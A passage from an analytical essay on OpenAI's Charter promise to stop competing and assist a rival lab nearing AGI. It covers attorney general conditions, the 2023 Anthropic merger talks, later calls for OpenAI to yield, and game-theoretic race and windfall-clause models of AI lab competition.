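Only the last of these has clearly changed anything that bears on the clause, and it is uncertain how much the campaign contributed. The attorneys general had their own lawyers and their own reasons for wanting commitments from OpenAI. The campaign had also asked them to keep the caps on investors' profits, but OpenAI ended the caps. The Charter condition may have survived because it required little of OpenAI, which agreed to publish a document that was already on its website, whereas keeping the caps could have cost its investors an enormous amount.

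The condition still matters because it gives two officials, both with the power to sue, a reason to ask about the promise. No brief or complaint has given a rival lab, an employee or a donor such a reason.

Some of the critics' arguments could now help OpenAI. If an attorney general tried to enforce the clause, OpenAI's lawyers could quote Encode's suggestion that a for-profit company could not legally yield to a rival, or the former employees' claim that a restructured OpenAI could not credibly promise to yield. The attorney general's best reply would be that both briefs were written against a plan OpenAI later abandoned, under which the nonprofit would have lost control.

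## Why no lab has invoked such a clause

OpenAI has never announced that a rival met the conditions of its promise, and no other lab appears to have stopped competing to assist a rival in this way. OpenAI came closest to combining with a rival in November 2023, when its directors discussed merging with Anthropic.

### The merger talks of November 2023

The main evidence is sworn testimony by Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist and a director when the board dismissed Altman on a Friday. By that weekend, the board was discussing a merger with Anthropic. According to Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*, Sutskever testified in Musk's lawsuit that Anthropic at first expressed "excitement" and that the other directors were "a lot more supportive" of the idea than he was. The talks ended quickly because of "practical obstacles" that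 Anthropic raised.

Marketing AI Institute suggests these obstacles probably involved the two companies' investor agreements, and that the merger would probably have put Amodei in charge. Sutskever identified Helen Toner as the director who suggested the merger, but Toner publicly disputed this when the deposition came out.

Nobody involved appears to have linked the talks to the stop-and-assist clause, which did not fit the situation well. OpenAI had the strongest model on the market, so Anthropic was not ahead, and the directors needed someone to run the company because they had just dismissed its chief executive. Still, the talks show that directors with no duty to investors would consider handing OpenAI to a competitor and could start negotiating within days.

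### The calls of 2026

By 2026 some people thought the clause already applied. daily.dev's *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race* summarises a blog post that argues this from Altman's predictions, which put AGI roughly two years away, and from public leaderboards, which ranked OpenAI's best models behind those of Anthropic and Google. If OpenAI was two years from AGI, a rival ahead of it must have been closer, which would meet the Charter's example trigger. The post was mainly meant to contrast OpenAI's founding principles with its economic incentives.

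The argument is stronger than it may look because it relies on forecasts by OpenAI's chief executive. But a lab can lead public rankings without being closest to AGI. The argument also takes the rival's values for granted and leaves open whether OpenAI should help Anthropic or Google. The case for helping Anthropic became stronger later in the year, when Anthropic led the public rankings and METR found that the company's progress had sped up.

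No reply from OpenAI is publicly known. That spring, it behaved like an ordinary competitor. After Anthropic announced a more powerful model called Mythos, OpenAI sent some of its investors a note claiming a key advantage over Anthropic in computing capacity, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026). There is no public sign that OpenAI asked whether Mythos brought Anthropic close to AGI, though it may have done so privately.

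Later that month OpenAI published new principles, which don't mention stepping aside. In them, OpenAI calls itself "a much larger force in the world" and pledges to be transparent about when and how its principles change (Euronews, 2026). *Their principles*, in the newsletter caput, counts 12 mentions of AGI in the Charter and two in the new document. Some critics concluded that the promise was gone, though the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in September. If OpenAI regards the promise as withdrawn, its pledge of transparency is a reason to say so.

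### Whether anyone has checked

The simplest explanation is that no rival has met the condition. This probably explains the period up to 2025, when OpenAI was usually the leading lab or close to it and few forecasters expected AGI within two years. If there was a 5% chance each year that a qualifying rival would appear, the chance of none appearing in eight years would be 0.95⁸, or about 66%. Eight years without using the clause would therefore be unsurprising, even for a lab that meant to honour it.

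The answer is less certain for 2026. It is now reasonable to forecast that Anthropic will build AGI within two years, but OpenAI could plausibly doubt that Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI's unreleased models.

Another explanation is that nobody has checked, since the Charter makes nobody responsible for doing so. If OpenAI's board had reviewed its rivals and found that none qualified, it would probably have left some trace, such as published criteria or a short statement. OpenAI had a good reason to make such a statement once people were calling on it to yield. The lack of one is only moderate evidence that nobody checked, because boards rarely publish their deliberations, but it fits that explanation at least as well as it fits a board that considered the question and said no.

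OpenAI would also decide for itself whether its promise applied. There is no decision to examine for bias, but the company has expressed two beliefs about itself, either of which would be a reason not to yield. In April it told investors that it had an advantage over Anthropic, and in September Brockman told reporters that he believed OpenAI had reached AGI. Both beliefs may be sincere, but a company that is raising money has strong reasons to hold them.

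### Distrust between the labs

There is better evidence that each lab thinks it is the safer one. In early 2026 OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon, just as the government was punishing Anthropic for refusing similar terms. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei told Anthropic's employees that OpenAI's messaging was "mendacious" and "safety theater". Altman had recently accused Anthropic of "doublespeak" and called one of its advertising campaigns "clearly dishonest".

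Before the deal, Altman had written in an internal memo that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines, and 70 OpenAI employees had signed an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided", according to Frontier Voices. OpenAI reached its own agreement that same week. Anthropic's leaders could easily conclude that OpenAI would break its promises of solidarity when it saw a commercial opportunity, and OpenAI's leaders were unlikely to call Anthropic "value-aligned" while accusing it of dishonesty.

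The mood had changed six months later, when Altman said in an interview that the industry needed to put egos and competition aside and suggested that a coordinated plan might come soon (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). The labs may still have distrusted each other, since distrust of competitors can itself be a reason to support limits that apply to everyone. To yield, a lab would have to trust one of those competitors with AGI.

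### Help the leader may not want, and racers who remain

The leading project might refuse OpenAI's help. This explains little about why the clause has not been invoked so far, because OpenAI has never publicly offered help under it, but it may matter a great deal in future. The evidence from the 2023 talks is mixed, since Anthropic was interested and then raised obstacles. Today Anthropic would probably welcome more computing capacity but hesitate to let OpenAI's staff see its unreleased models.

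Anthropic's conduct supports the explanation that other labs would keep racing if one yielded. In February 2026 it dropped the central pledge of its safety policy, never to train a model without adequate safety guarantees in advance. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments did not seem sensible when AI was advancing so rapidly, according to Frontier Voices. The pledge concerned Anthropic's own training, not helping a rival. But if a lab with a reputation for caution thought a one-sided pause had become pointless, OpenAI could make the same argument against yielding while Google, xAI and Meta kept going.

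### Money and law

Investors, commercial partners and antitrust law could obstruct a board that wanted to invoke such a clause. The earliest known example is from Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, in 2019. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes an account in which Amodei, then at OpenAI, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. The top demand was to preserve the merge-and-assist clause, and Altman agreed to it. As the deal was closing in June, Amodei discovered a provision that let Microsoft block any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled. Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud.

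This account rests largely on one participant's memory, and the remark is an exaggeration. The Charter promises assistance, which OpenAI could still have given by lending a rival staff or computing power. But the provision would have ruled out a merger, the fullest kind of help, little more than a year after OpenAI published its promise. It is unconfirmed whether Microsoft still had this power in November 2023 or has it now.

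Apart from that weekend, OpenAI's directors are not known to have tried to hand anything over to a rival, so investors and regulators have had no attempt to block, though they may have discouraged the directors from trying.

### A model of the choice

A simple model helps show which of these explanations matter most. Suppose OpenAI is behind one rival and must either keep racing or assist it. If OpenAI races, it wins with probability *q*. AGI turns out safe with probability *r* if OpenAI races and *c* if it assists. OpenAI values a safe AGI of its own at 1, a safe AGI built by the rival at *v*, and a disaster at 0.

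Racing is then worth *r*(*q* + (1 − *q*)*v*) and assisting is worth *cv*. Assisting is better when

*cv* > *r*(*q* + (1 − *q*)*v*).

If *c* is greater than *r*(1 − *q*), this is the same as

*v* > *rq* / (*c* − *r*(1 − *q*)).

Suppose OpenAI has a 30% chance of winning, and AGI has a 60% chance of being safe after a race and 80% if OpenAI assists. OpenAI should assist if *v* is above 0.18/0.38, or about 0.47. At *v* = 0.6, assisting is worth 0.48 and racing is worth 0.43. These numbers and those in the table are illustrative, not estimates.

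| Case | *q* | *r* | *c* | Assist if *v* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| A third lab keeps racing, so helping achieves less | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| OpenAI is much further behind | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Racing is more dangerous | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| OpenAI overrates its chance of winning | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| OpenAI also overrates the safety of racing | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

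Adding a third lab raises the threshold from 0.47 to 0.78, even though assistance still makes AGI slightly safer than racing would. Letting OpenAI judge its own case could raise the threshold as much. In the last row, OpenAI is only moderately too optimistic, but it would refuse to yield unless it valued a rival's safe AGI almost as highly as its own.

OpenAI's belief that it is the safer lab has little effect on the threshold. With a 70% chance that AGI is safe if OpenAI wins the race and a 50% chance if the rival wins, the threshold is still about 0.47, because the rival would probably win anyway. Distrust matters much more if OpenAI thinks the rival would stay reckless after getting help, which lowers *c*, or would misuse even a safe AGI, which lowers *v*.

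Much of the disagreement about the clause is about *v*. OpenAI says in its Charter that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve a beneficial AGI. Taken literally, this means *v* is 1, so OpenAI should assist whenever *c* is greater than *r*, as it is in every row of the table. For a shareholder who would receive nothing from a rival's AGI, *v* might be close to 0.

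Fear of what the winner might do also lowers *v*. According to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, Altman told employees in October 2026 about three possible endgames. In one of them, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs" (the chips that run AI models). Someone who expected a rival to do that would see little value in helping it win, however safe its models were.

### The race model

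The best-known formal model of a race to AGI is by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016). *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates and builds on it. In the model, each lab has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a lab down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the lab with the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability of avoiding disaster.

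In the model, all labs have the same "enmity", *e*, which measures how bad it is for a lab if a rival wins, compared with a disaster. It equals 1 − *v* in the simple model above. If every lab knows the others' capabilities and the leader is ahead of the next lab by Δ, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a gap of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity would double the safety level to 0.4.

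Bova and colleagues treat μ = 2 and *e* = 0.5 as a typical race. With these values, the formula gives an average risk of disaster of 23% for two labs, 32% for three and 45% for five. If the lab in second place drops out of a three-lab race, the leader only has to stay ahead of the third lab, and the average risk falls from 32% to about 5%.

That average doesn't show the effect in close races, which matter most. Suppose the leader is 0.1 ahead of the second lab and 0.15 ahead of the third. When the second withdraws, the leader's safety rises from 0.2 to 0.3, and the risk of disaster falls only from 80% to 70%. Yielding therefore helps a great deal when the third lab is far behind, but not much in a close race. The original model doesn't include assistance, so neither calculation counts its effect.

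Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that a race often becomes more dangerous when labs know more about one another's capabilities. This complicates a stop-and-assist promise, because someone has to find out who is ahead to apply it. An outside assessor could reduce the problem by reporting the labs' positions only to the people who decide whether the promise applies.

### Why firms might keep a windfall pledge

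Under a windfall clause, AI developers promise to donate a large share of any enormous future profits to good causes. Bova and colleagues add this promise to the race model. This makes winning less attractive relative to losing, so every lab has less reason to cut corners. They assume the pledge takes effect only if all competitors sign it, so no lab has to commit before its rivals do.

Labs join if they do better when all of them pledge than when none do. In the typical two-lab race, they would rationally pledge the entire windfall if they considered the donations at most about 40% as bad as a disaster. They are more willing to join when there are more competitors or greater enmity, because they gain more from avoiding a disaster. Similarly, in the yield-or-race model, greater danger from racing lowers the threshold for assisting.

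Bova and colleagues conclude that firms would rarely want to withdraw after learning who was ahead, but their equations imply that a lab with a clear lead could want to. Suppose a leader has pledged everything and regards the donations as 40% as bad as a disaster. With the pledge, safety is complete and the leader's payoff is 0.6. If its lead would have let it choose a safety level of 0.8 without the pledge, its payoff would have been 0.8, so it would prefer to withdraw. It might still accept a smaller pledge.

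OpenAI's promise has the same weakness with the roles reversed. A windfall pledge costs the winner money and benefits the losers, while a stop-and-assist promise requires the lab that is behind to stop competing and help the leader. A lab may willingly make either promise before it knows its position, then regret it on finding out. The two promises could support each other, because a leader's pledge to share its profits would make a rival's AGI worth more to OpenAI. In the starting case, raising *v* from 0.4 to 0.5 would be enough to change OpenAI's decision.

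A windfall pledge is also easier to verify, because profits appear in a company's accounts. But as Bova and colleagues acknowledge, a company powerful enough to earn such profits might be able to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

### The argument against racing

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) challenges the assumption that racing is rational. The paper is mainly about countries, but much of its reasoning also applies to companies. People who favour racing see it as a prisoner's dilemma. If both sides hold back, each gets 3 points, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other side does.

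Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that these payoffs understate the danger to the winner, because racing raises the risk of an AI takeover, of misuse, and of a war to stop a competitor from getting AGI first. They also doubt that the first to build AGI could dominate everyone else. If they are right, *r* is lower and *v* is higher than supporters of racing think, and both differences favour assisting.

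They concede that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race. This is a serious problem for a promise by one company, because OpenAI cannot make Google stop by helping Anthropic. They prefer to influence what opponents do, through cooperation and perhaps carefully designed deterrence. That supports the shared limits the labs began to discuss in 2026 more than a promise to yield.

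The table also assigns 0 to a side that holds back while the other races. A lab that assists a careful leader can do better than 0, because it improves the odds of a good outcome and may bargain for a share of the benefits. Assisting, unlike simply dropping out, can therefore be worth choosing even when the leader keeps racing.

### Whether an unused promise has value

A promise can be useful even if it is never invoked. Amodei's list of demands shows that staff could use the clause as a bargaining point inside OpenAI. Critics and attorneys general can judge OpenAI by it, as a standard the company chose for itself. The clause could even make the leading lab more careful before OpenAI stops competing. In the race model, a leader cuts safety because it fears the lab behind it, so a leader that firmly expected OpenAI to stop would have less reason to hurry.

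This last benefit depends on the leader believing the promise. Anthropic's chief executive has called OpenAI's leaders dishonest and thinks they undermined this clause in 2019, so he is unlikely to extend a safety test by several months because of their promise.

The opposing case is that the clause only reassures people. OpenAI gained goodwill from it immediately, but would have to honor it only if a rival qualified and somebody made OpenAI act. Engineers may have joined, and officials may have worried less, because of a safeguard that nobody had made workable. Amodei's account of 2019, if accurate, is a fairly pure example of such reassurance, because OpenAI kept the wording he cared about while giving Microsoft the power to block a merger.

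Non-use alone doesn't show whether OpenAI is sincere, because a sincere lab would also have left the clause unused for most of these years. A better test is whether OpenAI has prepared to use it. OpenAI could name someone to assess its rivals, publish criteria and ask Microsoft to waive any remaining veto, all while continuing to compete. It has not publicly done any of these things in more than eight years. The clause still gives outsiders something to hold OpenAI to, but a rival would be unwise to plan on OpenAI's help.
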